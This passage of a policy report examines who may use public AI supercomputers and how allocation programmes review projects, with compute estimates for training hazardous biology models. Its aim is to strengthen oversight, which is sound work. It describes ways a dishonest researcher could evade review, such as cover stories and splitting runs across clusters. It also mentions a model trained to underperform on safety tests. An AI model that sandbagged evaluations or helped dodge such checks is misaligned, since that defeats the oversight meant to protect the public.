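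The rules are far stricter at the weapons laboratories. The order, which follows a law Congress passed in 2024, bars any "citizen or agent" of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, and from plants that produce nuclear weapons. Only the Secretary of Energy or the head of the nuclear security agency can make an exception, and must certify to Congress that it serves national security. An American can be an agent, so this is one of the few rules at the laboratories that might stop Miller.

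From late 2017 to December 2019, the department exempted universities doing fundamental research, provided that foreign nationals didn't use its facilities, according to a background page from Berkeley Lab. It then withdrew the exemption. The current order still exempts information if researchers have documented that they will publish it, unless it concerns a sensitive subject.

Individual laboratories add bans for their own computers. NLR refuses citizens of Cuba, Iran, Syria, Sudan and North Korea, as well as anyone located there or in Crimea. This is stricter than the department's order, which allows a laboratory to approve an Iranian with a green card. The *Data Protection Policy* of Idaho National Laboratory (INL) bars citizens of countries "listed on OFAC Website". That wording should keep the policy up to date, but it is vague, because OFAC's programmes range from near-total embargoes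 to sanctions on a few individuals.

HPCMP bars citizens of the same five countries as NLR, and so did Oak Ridge's computing facility, OLCF, in a policy archived in 2020. That policy took its list from an export rule about shipping computers and applied it to people who wanted to log in. It also prohibited work on behalf of those countries' nationals, so an American could not have run a job for an Iranian friend. China, the main US competitor in AI, was not on the list. At these centres, embargo rules have mostly covered countries with which the United States has little trade, while Chinese citizens have gone through the slower process of individual review.

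### NSF's new policy and the CREATE AI Act

NSF has concentrated on employers. On 8 July 2026 it announced that it would stop funding research collaborations with organisations on a wide range of restricted-party lists, or with their employees. According to the law firm Steptoe (2026), the senior people on an NSF project also can't hold a position at a listed organisation or accept research support from one. Universities and senior researchers must certify compliance when they submit a proposal. A university that knowingly or recklessly makes a false certification could face penalties under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government.

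This policy would stop Miller but not Li, unless she wrote a paper with him. Steptoe notes that NSF hasn't defined "research collaboration" and advises universities to check joint publications, visiting scholars and shared data. It is also unclear whether an allocation of computing time counts as NSF support as a grant does. If it does, a project could break the rules because of a co-author who never had an account on the cluster.

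NSF planned to introduce the policy in the fiscal year that began on 1 October 2026. *DoD, NSF update policies on restricted entities* (Washburn, 2026) told researchers at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln on 2 September that NSF was already applying the restrictions in some reviews of proposals and awards. It also describes a Defense Department rule that forbids using the department's money for fundamental research with organisations on any of 13 lists, or with their equipment. Intending to publish the results may still take a project outside export law, but it is no longer enough to meet these funders' rules.

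The *CREATE AI Act*, a bill that Senator Todd Young and three colleagues introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2026, would make NAIRR a permanent programme under NSF. Researchers, educators and students would qualify if they were based in the United States and affiliated with an eligible US organisation, such as a university, a non-profit or a small company with federal funding. The bill would exclude anyone "employed by a foreign country" on a list in defence law (China, Russia, Iran and North Korea) or authorised by such a country to act for it.

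Eligibility doesn't depend on citizenship, so Li would qualify. A Canadian professor in Toronto would not, because she isn't based in the United States. Miller would not qualify while he lived in Beijing. If he moved back to Ohio, joined a university and kept a paid post at a Chinese state institute, the exclusion would probably still apply to him, although "employed by a foreign country" doesn't obviously describe a professor's job.

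NSF would have to make sure that users meet this condition, but the bill doesn't specify how. A declaration and a CV check might be enough to identify an open employment relationship. To identify someone acting secretly for a foreign government, NSF would need the kind of information that the Department of Energy gets from counterintelligence staff, for American users as well as foreign ones.

### The senators' case for a ban

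Other members of Congress want to exclude Chinese citizens from the national laboratories altogether. The US Senate's *GATE Act of 2025* (2025), which Tom Cotton introduced with Mike Lee and four other senators, would bar nationals of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba from the laboratories' premises, information and technology. It would also remove people who already have approval. The bill exempts US citizens and green-card holders, although the department currently reviews green-card holders.

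Cotton and ten other Republican senators set out the argument in January 2026, in a letter to Energy Secretary Chris Wright. They were particularly concerned about the Genesis Mission, the department's programme to use its data and supercomputers for AI, and argued that Chinese nationals could undermine it. Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Senators to Wright* (2026) gives three reasons why they think vetting isn't a sufficient safeguard:

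- so many Chinese nationals apply that counterintelligence staff can't keep up;
- China hides people's links to the Communist Party, so vetting is unlikely to find them;
- the Chinese government can force someone to hand over what they learned, even if they don't work for it.

In a June 2026 U.S. Senate letter, Cotton and Lee wrote that China's National Intelligence Law requires Chinese citizens, wherever they live, to cooperate with its intelligence services. They asked the department how it would reduce remote access and whether it would cap the number of Chinese nationals in unclassified research.

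The supporters of a ban have published several figures on access. Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026) has the earliest annual one, from the Senate Intelligence Committee:

| Fiscal year | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Over 8,000 | Citizens of China and Russia with access, out of about 40,000 foreign citizens |
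| 2024 | About 3,200 | Chinese nationals approved for access, without green-card holders |
| 2025 | About 1,900 | Short-term visits by Chinese nationals |
| 2025 | About 1,300 | Long-term research assignments |
| 2025 | About 2,100 | Chinese nationals in formal employment |
| 2025 | Over 5,000 | Times that Chinese nationals used facilities, in person or remotely |

These figures show that access by Chinese nationals is common, but not whether it is rising or falling, because each year's figure counts something different. The last figure may count the same person many times. It also covers every kind of user facility, including X-ray sources and microscopes, so it gives little indication of how many Chinese nationals used a supercomputer.

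The claim about overworked staff is plausible. Berkeley Lab asks for 60 days to process people from sensitive countries and reports that reviews take nearly that long. But slow reviews aren't necessarily poor, and the department could hire more reviewers or accept fewer requests.

The claim about hidden affiliations is harder to answer, because ACCESS struggled to confirm even ordinary employers, and someone with a government's help could probably build a convincing CV. But a government that can hide a researcher's links could also recruit someone with a different passport, whom a ban on Chinese citizens would not exclude.

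The senators' best argument for a citizenship rule is that researchers could be coerced. Vetting looks for existing ties, and an honest researcher may have none until an official puts pressure on her family. But the same could happen to a green-card holder, whom the GATE Act exempts. The bill would therefore not cover a group that its main sponsor thinks is important, given the complaint in the January letter that the figure of 3,200 left out green-card holders.

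Neither letter describes a case in which a Chinese national misused a laboratory's computers. As chairman of the Intelligence Committee, Cotton may have seen evidence that he can't publish, but the omission makes it hard for anyone outside government to judge how much a ban would achieve.

The Senate bill has made little progress. In June 2026, Senator Mike Lee's office complained in *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (2026) that Democrats on the Energy and Natural Resources Committee were blocking it. Representative Pat Harrigan introduced a House version on 13 August. According to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026), it went to the Science Committee with a single Republican sponsor. The Free Beacon had expected broad bipartisan support.

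### Vetting people one at a time

Under the Department of Energy's order, laboratories instead judge each request by its risk. A laboratory can refuse Li one project and allow her another, or end her access when it learns something new. It can also keep researchers who have no worrying ties, which a ban allows only through waivers.

The GATE Act would allow waivers, so it would keep some individual judgement. To grant one, the Secretary of Energy would have to consult counterintelligence staff and a senior FBI official, certify that the benefits of admitting the person outweigh the risks, and notify six congressional committees within 30 days. With thousands of requests a year, the Secretary would probably grant very few. The order and the bill differ mainly on what should happen when officials know nothing bad about a person but can't rule out a problem. A laboratory can usually admit that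 person under the order, but would have to turn them away under the bill.

The right restrictions seem to depend on how open the project is. If it will publish its methods, code and results, a foreign government that pressures a team member gains little beyond early access to that work and some practical skills. If the results are meant to stay inside a laboratory, as some of the Genesis Mission's may be, the same pressure could be very damaging. Young's position is at least consistent with this distinction. He signed the January letter calling for a ban at the laboratories, but his own bill would let Chinese citizens at US universities use NAIRR.

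The various rules treat Li and Miller in almost opposite ways:

| Rule | Li, Chinese citizen at a US university | Miller, US citizen at a listed institute in Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| ACCESS's policy | Admits her | Bars him |
| Department of Energy's order | Requires a review first | Does not cover him, except perhaps at weapons laboratories |
| NSF's policy of July 2026 | Allows her | Bars him from NSF-funded collaborations |
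| CREATE AI Act | Would make her eligible | Would exclude him |
| GATE Act | Would bar her without a waiver | Would not cover him |

The laboratories' rules would be stronger if they covered American employees of listed organizations. This would be a fairly small change, because the department already asks foreign nationals about their employers, and Miller's job is publicly known.

### A hazardous project run by an eligible citizen

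The biologist's colleague, who swaps her protein data for material useful in weapons work, could be a US citizen who has never left the country and has no foreign ties. He would pass all four tests. The GATE Act would remove Li from the laboratory next door but would not remove him. Individual vetting would not catch him either, because the department's order gives a laboratory no reason to look into his background.

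The order's requirement that a host understand a foreign national's work could help if it applied to him, because the host might notice if the work changed. To keep this manageable, Berkeley Lab's *Hosting Foreign National Assignees, Users and Visitors* (2025) limits the staff member who oversees outside users' daily work to ten foreign nationals on site at a time. But the limit doesn't count people who only log in remotely, as most cluster users do, and an American user has no host. Giving every user a host would take a lot of staff time, and a host could still miss a change of training data.

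Some centres restrict the work itself for every user. NLR prohibits using its machines to design or develop nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons, and Oak Ridge's archived policy had a similar ban. These rules give staff clear grounds for closing the colleague's account if they find out what he is doing. They wouldn't necessarily cover a careless researcher who publishes a dangerous model by mistake, since she isn't designing a weapon.

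The European questionnaires go a little further by asking about the project before it starts. SNIC asked everyone whether the outcome of their research could be a dual-use item, and told those who answered "not sure" to consult an export control officer as well. This could help a careless but honest researcher, although the officer might not object if nothing was leaving the European Union.

GWDG asks each PI to check whether a project could produce knowledge or technology that others could directly misuse to cause serious harm, which is close to the question that matters for hazardous training. But the answer has no effect on access if everyone on the project comes from a country without an embargo, so under these rules a German team that declares a dangerous biology project gets the same computing time as one that declares a weather model. GWDG could send every project that a PI marks as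 dual-use to an expert reviewer, regardless of the team's nationalities, but it would still depend on the PI to classify the project honestly.

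## Reviewing the project, with more scrutiny for larger requests

An eligible researcher still has to show that her project merits time on the machine. Most programmes examine large requests much more closely than small ones. This lets beginners start quickly and lets expert reviewers concentrate on the projects that could waste the most computing time. The extra scrutiny helps against hazardous training only if larger requests are also more dangerous.

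### The four ACCESS project types

ACCESS has four project types and measures three of them in credits. The limits in this table come from ACCESS's *Project Types*, and the documents from ACCESS's *Prepare Requests*:

| Project type | Credit limit | Main document | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 400,000 | Summary of the planned work | Check of eligibility and choice of machine |
| Discover | 1,500,000 | One-page description | Check of eligibility and choice of machine |
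| Accelerate | 3,000,000 | Three-page description | Merit review by panel members |
| Maximize | None (ACCESS awards time on specific machines) | Proposal of up to ten pages, plus up to five on the program's performance | Merit review by the full panel, twice a year |

A graduate student who leads an Explore or Discover project usually needs a signed letter from an adviser confirming that the adviser knows about the request and will guide the work.

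For an Explore project, the biologist could write a paragraph saying that she will fine-tune a published model on protein data. For Discover, she would add a page about her objectives and the GPUs, storage and software she needs. An Accelerate request would have to include an estimate of GPU-hours, the number of separate computations, the methods, and her team's experience. A reviewer would learn roughly how much training she plans to do only from the Accelerate request.

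A Maximize request also needs timings from test runs, so that reviewers can see whether the program runs faster with more GPUs. ACCESS lists two omissions related to waste as grounds for rejection: leaving out these timings and failing to describe the other computers the team could use.

The panelists are volunteers from universities, laboratories and companies who serve for about three years. ACCESS assigns each Maximize request to panelists who know the field, and it can bring in outside experts if none of them do. Panelists can't review requests from their own institution, their former students or their recent collaborators. This rule is fair to the other applicants, but it excludes the people most likely to know what goes on in the PI's laboratory.

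The panel recommends how much computing time each project should get. In one round, ACCESS (2024) awarded 90 projects more than 4 million GPU-hours and a much larger amount of ordinary processor time. The average project received 90% of what it had requested. When ACCESS does cut or refuse a request, the main reason is that the principal investigator hasn't justified the amount.

### How many GPU-hours the credits buy

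Credits are hard to picture, so it helps to convert them into time on DeltaAI, the cluster that the biologist wants to use. The University of Illinois, which hosts it, tells its researchers to ask ACCESS for an Explore or Discover project if they need less than 11,250 hours on an H100 GPU. That figure is presumably the Discover limit, which gives an exchange rate of:

1,500,000 credits ÷ 11,250 GPU-hours ≈ 133 credits per GPU-hour

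At that rate, an Explore project is worth about 3,000 GPU-hours and an Accelerate project about 22,500. ACCESS releases only half the credits at the start, so the biologist would begin an Explore project with about 1,500 GPU-hours, enough to run two of DeltaAI's four-GPU nodes continuously for nearly eight days.

Each machine has its own exchange rate. Purdue University's computing centre, RCAC, says a full Explore project is worth about 6,000 GPU-hours on the university's Anvil cluster.

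A PI might try to avoid the panel by splitting a large project into several small ones. ACCESS limits this by allowing a PI without a grant only one research project, and its *Credit Exchange and Calculator* caps the credits for any single grant at the Accelerate limit. But a PI with three grants could open three Discover projects without panel review. Together these would be worth about 33,750 GPU-hours on DeltaAI, 50% more than an Accelerate project.

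Researchers at Illinois can also get time on DeltaAI without going through ACCESS. According to NCSA's *DeltaAI Allocations*, they can ask the centre directly for time to test an idea, on a first-come, first-served basis, if they explain why the project doesn't suit ACCESS. A separate university programme considers researchers ACCESS has turned down. That is reasonable when the problem was a missing grant or a poor estimate. But if ACCESS ever refused a project because it looked dangerous, the local staff would need to know the reason.

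### Where other programmes draw the line

The NAIRR pilot varies the number of reviewers more than the paperwork. Its standard proposal is at most three pages, and a 2024 version of the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* set no upper limit on the computing time a team could request. In a January presentation, *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026) explain that each proposal gets two or more reviewers, depending on its size and complexity. The reviewers judge whether the project fits the pilot's focus areas, whether the team is ready to start, and whether the method is feasible and the estimate of computing time makes sense.

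Start-up projects, which last up to three months and use one machine, have a lighter application process. Applicants fill in an online form, can attach a one-page document, and get an answer within two weeks.

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's *AI Factories Access Calls* lists three routes for companies that want to use EuroHPC's AI machines: Playground, Fast Lane and Large Scale. Playground is for small companies and beginners. They submit a brief application, and the Joint Undertaking takes at most two working days to check that they are eligible and that the work is technically suitable.

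Fast Lane is for companies that already know how to use a supercomputer and need up to 50,000 GPU-hours, according to EXCELLERAT, a European centre for engineering software. It is first come, first served. Companies that need more must use Large Scale, where EuroHPC JU evaluates proposals and selects among them twice a month.

Some applicants skip the evaluation. According to a presentation by the ADR Association (2025), a European AI and robotics body, EuroHPC accepts certain projects without further review if they have already won an award from the European Innovation Council, which funds start-ups. ACCESS similarly relies on earlier grant reviews to assess the science. Both programmes depend on another organisation's reviewers, who were deciding whether to fund the work and may not have thought much about misuse.

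The UK AI Research Resource also sorts requests by size. Its Gateway route gives first-time users and people testing their code up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months, according to *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* by UKRI, the government's main research funder. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* also lists a Rapid Access route, which offers small and medium organisations up to 20,000 GPU-hours, and an Open Access route, which offers 50,000 to 1.4 million. Open Access projects must fit a priority area, and these include medical research and engineering biology, so the largest awards are open to some of the subjects where a hazardous model is most plausible.

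On Innovator, a separate route for larger projects, UKRI has tried an unusual system called distributed peer review, in which applicants assess one another's proposals. This gives UKRI plenty of reviewers who understand current AI methods, and one of them might recognise that a proposed model would be dangerous. But the reviewers are competing for the same machine and have little reason to spend long on a rival's proposal.

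These programmes set very different thresholds for closer review. The National Center for Atmospheric Research processes requests for up to 2,500 GPU-hours on its Derecho machine as they arrive and sends larger ones to a twice-yearly panel, according to UCAR, which manages the centre. ACCESS's panel reviews requests above roughly 11,250 GPU-hours on DeltaAI. Companies can get up to 50,000 GPU-hours from EuroHPC on a first-come, first-served basis.

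The machines have different GPUs, so these numbers aren't exactly comparable. Still, the highest threshold is 20 times the lowest, and training a model in Europe doesn't reduce its risk by that much. The programmes probably set their thresholds according to how much computing time they can allocate and how many reviewers they can find.

### What applicants must disclose about sensitive work

NAIRR does want to know about some kinds of sensitive work. In the part of the proposal about technical support, applicants have to mention any restrictions on the project, and Dahan and colleagues give these examples:

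- code that falls under export controls;
- material covered by ITAR, the US rules on military technology;
- datasets or results that belong to a company;
- personal health information.

The answers help NAIRR choose a suitable machine. A team with hospital records needs one that can protect them, and some federal facilities also need to know each user's citizenship. In the instructions for its first call, the NAIRR Pilot told teams with such restrictions to explain the security, privacy and access issues as well.

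None of this covers what the finished model could do. NAIRR's instructions for the first call and its January 2026 guidance contain no question about dangerous model capabilities or biosecurity. ACCESS's published instructions for its four project types contain none either, and neither does the checklist its panel uses to rate proposals. Applicants fill in ACCESS's form after logging in, so it could contain further questions, but the panel has no published criterion for judging the answers.

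NAIRR's first call gave priority to research on "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", such as testing AI systems or making them harder to attack. This priority didn't require projects on other topics to show that their models were safe. EuroHPC JU (2025) likewise describes one of its calls as supporting "ethical artificial intelligence". That phrase might lead a reviewer to object to an obviously harmful project, but by itself it gives little guidance on a protein model that has both medical and military uses.

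Export-control review addresses weapons more directly. The National Center for Computational Sciences (NCCS), which runs the large computers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, required every PI to sign an agreement before it opened accounts for the project. A version of the agreement archived in 2008 required a complete description of the research, which the laboratory reviewed for export-control concerns and for fit with the Department of Energy's priorities. The laboratory checked the description against the part of the export rules that restricts certain users and uses, including work on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. If the rules applied, the PI had to work with the laboratory's export control officers.

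However, these officers were looking for work that export law restricts. They might have found no reason to object to an American team that planned to fine-tune a published model on published biology papers, even if the resulting model would have been dangerous.

Other centres keep sensitive work off the machine. NERSC, a Department of Energy computing centre at Berkeley Lab, supports open research and excludes classified military information, export-controlled code and data, and personal and health information. A NERSC policy dated January 2019 also prohibits any military or defence use, although another clause lets users request written approval to bring in some kinds of controlled material. Like NLR's ban on weapons work, NERSC's ban does not clearly cover a civilian researcher who accidentally trains a hazardous model.

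### Open systems and secure enclaves

Programmes also sort projects by how sensitive their data is. Most academic clusters are open systems, where users can upload their own files and download the results. Confidential data goes to a secure enclave, a closed environment that lets approved researchers analyse the data but restricts what they can copy out.

The Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health lead NAIRR Secure, the part of the NAIRR pilot for research with data that needs special protection. According to *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, a guide from Columbia University's IT department (CUIT), NAIRR Secure is assembling enclaves and privacy tools, looking for ways to combine confidential datasets safely, and working out what a permanent service would need. It is also studying how the enclaves could work with the open part of NAIRR.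 One of the pilot's existing machines is an enclave for statistical analysis of federal data.

Many organisations that hold confidential data use a framework called the Five Safes to decide who may access it. Staff consider the project, the people, the setting, the data and the outputs separately, and can be less strict about one if another is very secure. For example, a researcher might get more detailed medical records if she can only view them inside a secure enclave.

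The framework protects data from users. Hazardous training is a different problem, in which people outside the cluster need protection from the finished model. Staff could use the same five headings, but they would have to ask different questions:

| Heading | For patient records | For a possibly hazardous model |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this a proper use of the records? | Could the finished model help someone cause serious harm? |
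| Safe people | Will the researchers keep the records confidential? | Might they misuse the model or release it carelessly? |
| Safe settings | Can anyone copy the records out? | Can anyone copy the weights out? |
| Safe data | Have staff removed names and other identifying details? | Would the training data teach the model dangerous skills? |
| Safe outputs | Do the results reveal anything about a patient? | What can the model do? |

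A project can use confidential data but carry little risk of misuse, or the reverse. A hospital team that trains a model to find tumours in scans needs an enclave because the scans belong to real patients, but the model is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. A team that fine-tunes a model on published papers about viruses has no confidential data, so it would go to an open system, where it would face fewer checks than the hospital team and could download the weights at any time.

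In many enclaves, staff inspect results before a researcher can take them away. This is still an interesting precedent for hazardous training, where the right moment to intervene would be before the user has a copy of the weights.

Inspecting the model would be much harder, though, than checking whether a row in a table of averages describes a single patient, which a statistician can do by reading the table. Nobody can tell what a model has learned by reading its billions of weights, so staff would have to run it and test it. They would need specialists to design the tests and some way to know that the user hadn't trained the model to underperform on them.

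Holding back weights would also go against NAIRR's general policy that teams must make their research products openly available. For most projects, this openness benefits other researchers, but NAIRR would need an exception for a team that discovers halfway through that its model has become dangerous. Without one, a responsible PI who decides not to publish could appear to be breaking the rules.

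### Relying on the PI's description

Reviewers judge a project from a document that the PI wrote, so they have few ways to find out if the PI is lying. Suppose the biologist herself wants a weapons model and describes it as research on enzymes. The panel can tell her that her estimate of GPU-hours is wrong, but it can't see the data she intends to use.

The link to a grant helps a little. ACCESS requires the objectives of a grant-funded project to match those in the grant, or to be part of them. The biologist would need a cover story that fits something a funder has already approved, and the panel could compare her request with the grant. If she had no grant, reviewers would assess the scientific merit themselves, more carefully for larger requests. For an Explore project, they would have little more than her summary and her CV.

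The estimate of computing time can also expose a bad cover story. If she asked for 20,000 GPU-hours to fine-tune a small enzyme model, an experienced reviewer should wonder why. But a careful liar would describe a harmless project that would plausibly need that much time. She could even carry out the harmless project with half the time and use the rest for the weapons model.

ACCESS requires companies to show that they will publish their work, and screens their requests further to confirm it. This is meant to prevent companies from using public computing time for private profit. An allocation programme can therefore add a check for a particular concern without sending every request to a full panel.

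### Projects that change after approval

Even an honest PI can't describe everything in advance. When she applies, her team may not have written the training code or chosen all the data, and research plans change for good reasons. A reviewer who approves the protein project is therefore approving only what the team intends to do.

The UK programme partly addresses this problem by holding back computing time. For an Innovator award, UKRI expects the team to have already used the machine under a smaller award. If it hasn't, UKRI treats the first month as a trial and releases the full amount only after the team has shown that its plan works and can scale up. Staff can therefore base the larger decision on a real program and its results. They currently check that the project is feasible, so a hazardous model that trains smoothly would pass. They could also ask about the data and the model's abilities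 then, without adding another stage.

ACCESS's progress report has a similar function. By the time the PI submits it to get the rest of the credits, the project may have used about 1,500 GPU-hours on DeltaAI if it is an Explore project, 5,625 if it is Discover, or 11,250 if it is Accelerate. A team that needs no more than that can finish training before anyone at ACCESS reads about its progress. The PI must still submit a final report, in which she should mention any significant departure from the plan, but by then the team may have long since moved the weights off the cluster.

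Maximize projects go even longer between reviews. ACCESS normally awards their time for a full year and doesn't hold back half of it until they submit a progress report. Their next report is due with the renewal request, usually about three months before the award ends. The largest projects therefore get the most careful review at the beginning but can go about nine months without another. Reviewers may reasonably trust these teams more because they have had to show detailed plans and test results. Those plans and results are good evidence that a team knows how to use a supercomputer, but much weaker evidence that it will stick to its subject.

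NAIRR asks its teams to report sooner. According to CUIT, PIs send updates of two or three paragraphs after one month and after six months, followed by a three-page final report. The first update could catch a change of direction while most of the project's time remains, though it is short and the PI writes it.

Oak Ridge went further in the agreement archived in 2008, in which the PI promised to keep all work within the approved project and to report any change in its scope. The laboratory would then reassess whether the project matched the department's priorities and whether it raised export-control concerns. The PI also agreed to hand over relevant files if NCCS or another government agency audited the project.

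The promise to report changes is useful with an honest PI who hasn't thought about the risks. Suppose the biologist decides to add data on toxins because it improves her model. She may see this as a small scientific decision, but if she has to report it, someone else can consider the risks. The promise is much less useful against her colleague, who swaps the data without telling her, because she can't report a change she doesn't know about and he has no reason to report it himself.

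An audit is the best check against a dishonest project description because it doesn't depend on anyone volunteering information. Staff could ask to see the training data and compare it with the proposal. They could only do this for a few projects, and a user with some warning could delete the files. But a dishonest user who knows an audit is possible has to keep convincing harmless data and results, which is more work than writing a convincing abstract.

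The PI doesn't need to report some changes separately, because they already require permission. ACCESS reviews a project again when it moves up to a larger type, and resource providers have to agree when a team transfers time to another machine. Staff could ask at both points whether the training data or the purpose of the model has changed. This wouldn't catch the colleague if he stays on the same machine within the same allocation.

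### Small requests on dangerous subjects

Light review of small requests is sensible for almost everything ACCESS allocates. Many Explore projects are for classes, student theses, or researchers testing whether their program runs. A panel that read ten pages about each one would spend most of its time on projects that would do little harm if they went wrong. Small projects also produce the test results that reviewers need to judge a larger request.

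The danger of a training run can depend more on its subject than on its size. The biologist could use 1,500 GPU-hours to fine-tune a published model on weapons data, while a climate group uses a million to train a harmless weather model. Because larger requests get more scrutiny, the climate group would face the full panel, while the biologist would need only a summary and a CV.

Programmes could keep their size limits and add a few questions for every applicant. Applicants might say whether they will train or fine-tune a model on data about dangerous pathogens, toxins or methods of breaking into computers, whether they plan to release the weights, and how they will test the model first. Most would answer "no" to the question about data and get no further questions. If an applicant answered "yes", a specialist would review the request, even for a small Explore project. ACCESS already brings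 in outside experts for Maximize requests that its panel can't judge, so it could do the same for a small number of other requests.

The question would need careful wording. If it covered all biology, it would bring in thousands of harmless projects, and reviewers would soon be approving them automatically. But a researcher could truthfully answer "no" about an equally dangerous model if the question named only a few pathogens. The specialist would also have to accept that some worrying projects are legitimate. A team studying whether published models can help with weapons may need to fine-tune one on alarming data, and should probably do so inside an enclave, without releasing the result.

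The questions on the form would mostly help with careless researchers, who would otherwise have nothing to prompt them to think about misuse before publishing a model's weights. Someone who intends to build a weapon will lie. At the moment, a user who trains a hazardous model for an approved biology project could claim that nobody told him it was forbidden. A false answer on the form would give the centre a clear reason to close his account, if it ever found out what he had trained.

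## How much compute a hazardous model needs, and what it costs to rent elsewhere

Allocation programmes measure requests in GPU-hours or credits, while laws on AI models use floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Converting a project's allocation into FLOP shows how large a model it could train and which legal thresholds it could reach. GPU-hours also have a market price, so a FLOP figure can be converted into the cost of renting the computing time commercially, which a user might do after a public cluster refuses a request.

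### From parameters and tokens to GPU-hours

The compute for a training run depends mainly on two numbers. The first is how many parameters the model has, which for this purpose means its weights. The second is how many tokens it trains on. Tokens are the small pieces into which a program splits its data, such as part of a word, one letter of DNA or one building block of a protein. A common rule of thumb is:

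training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is roughly the number of operations that training takes for each weight and token. To make a prediction, the program multiplies the weight by a number and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations. Working out how to adjust the weight takes about twice as many, which brings the total to about six. The rule leaves out some of the work on very long inputs. If a model uses only part of its weights for each token, only that part counts. The rule is accurate enough here because the runs being compared differ by factors of thousands.

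GPUs never reach their advertised speed for long. A GPU of the H100 class has a peak near 10^15 FLOP per second at the precision that most training uses, but it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or for results from other GPUs. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a program actually achieves. A well-tuned run might manage 40%, which gives:

10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 × 3,600 seconds ≈ 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour

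Suppose the biologist fine-tunes a published model with 7 billion parameters on 1 billion tokens of protein data. This takes 6 × 7 billion × 1 billion, or about 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP, which is about 30 GPU-hours. One of DeltaAI's four-GPU nodes could finish that in a working day. If her program was badly tuned and reached only 10% of the GPUs' peak speed, she would need about 120 GPU-hours, still a small amount.

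If the model's developer originally trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the biologist's fine-tuning adds only one part in 15,000 to the total compute.

She would probably need more than one attempt, since researchers usually try several settings and versions of their data. But even an Explore project on DeltaAI would cover about a hundred runs of this size. Someone who wanted a hazardous model would be more likely to run short of suitable data, or of the expertise to judge the model's answers, than of compute.

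### What public allocations could train

The same conversion works for whole allocations. This table assumes H100-class GPUs at 40% utilisation:

| Allocation | GPU-hours | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| ACCESS Explore, on DeltaAI | 3,000 | 4 × 10^21 |
| ACCESS Discover, on DeltaAI | 11,250 | 1.6 × 10^22 |
| ACCESS Accelerate, on DeltaAI | 22,500 | 3.2 × 10^22 |
| EuroHPC Fast Lane, maximum | 50,000 | 7 × 10^22 |
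| UK Open Access, maximum | 1.4 million | 2 × 10^24 |

Some European machines have older GPUs with about a third of this peak speed, so a Fast Lane project on one of them would get proportionally less compute.

Large biological models fall within this range. The Arc Institute and its collaborators released Evo 2, a DNA model, in 2025. Its developers trained the smaller of its two main versions, which has 7 billion parameters, on about 2.4 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, that took about 10^23 FLOP, or 70,000 GPU-hours. An Accelerate project would cover about a third of that.

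The larger version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, so its training took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than the largest UK award would provide. ESM3, a protein model from EvolutionaryScale, took about half as much. A public programme could therefore support a biological model on the scale of the best-known ones, but only through its largest awards, for which reviewers read a full proposal.

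Size alone does not make either model hazardous. Evo 2's developers were worried about misuse, so they trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. Including those genomes would have barely changed the training compute, so nobody could tell from the FLOP count whether they had been left out.

### Legal thresholds

Three compute thresholds are useful for comparison. Two are in current laws, and the third comes from a US executive order that is no longer in force.

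- **The European Union: 10^25 FLOP.** Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model above this level is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce serious risks.
- **California: 10^26 FLOP.** The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models above this level. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.
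- **The former US order: 10^23 FLOP for biological models.** Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told companies to report to the government on models above 10^26 FLOP, but set a level a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, according to a later presidential notice on GovInfo. The revocation ended the order's biological threshold, and neither the EU nor California has an equivalent.

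The next table shows how long a run at each level would take on a machine the size of DeltaAI and on one with 5,000 GPUs, which is slightly smaller than Isambard-AI:

| Training compute | GPU-hours | Time on 608 GPUs | Time on 5,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 70,000 | 5 days | 14 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 7 million | 16 months | 58 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 70 million | 13 years | 580 days |

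A public allocation can reach only the lowest of these. A run of 10^23 FLOP would need about three Accelerate projects or a modest Open Access award. The EU threshold is about five times the largest Open Access award, and California's is about 50 times that award. Even if ACCESS had given one team all 4 million GPU-hours from its 2024 Maximize round, all on H100-class GPUs, it would have reached only about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

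The biggest public machines could physically do more. Germany's JUPITER has about 24,000 GPUs. At the same speed per GPU, a training run using all of them could pass the EU threshold in 12 days and California's in four months. But one team would need the entire machine for that time, and it couldn't arrange this without the centre's managers knowing.

A team could also stay below each programme's limits by splitting a training run across allocations. It could train on one cluster until its allocation there ran out, then copy the latest checkpoint to another and continue. Each centre would see only its own part of the run. Reviewers could ask whether a model has already been trained elsewhere, and with how much compute, but they would again depend on the PI's answer.

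### Why size doesn't identify small dangerous runs

Compute is a reasonable way to identify frontier training, the training of the most capable general models. These models have mostly become more capable as developers have used more compute to train them. Few organisations can afford a training run of 10^26 FLOP, and a run of that size is hard to hide from whoever owns the GPUs. A threshold at that level affects a handful of companies and almost no academic work.

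It works much less well for small runs. If the biologist's colleague swaps in the same amount of weapons-related data, his run still takes 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP, and even the revoked biological threshold is about 2,400 times higher.

Lawmakers could set a lower threshold, but one low enough to flag the colleague's project would also flag almost any job that kept a four-GPU node busy for a working day. Staff would have a long list of ordinary research projects and no reason to single his out.

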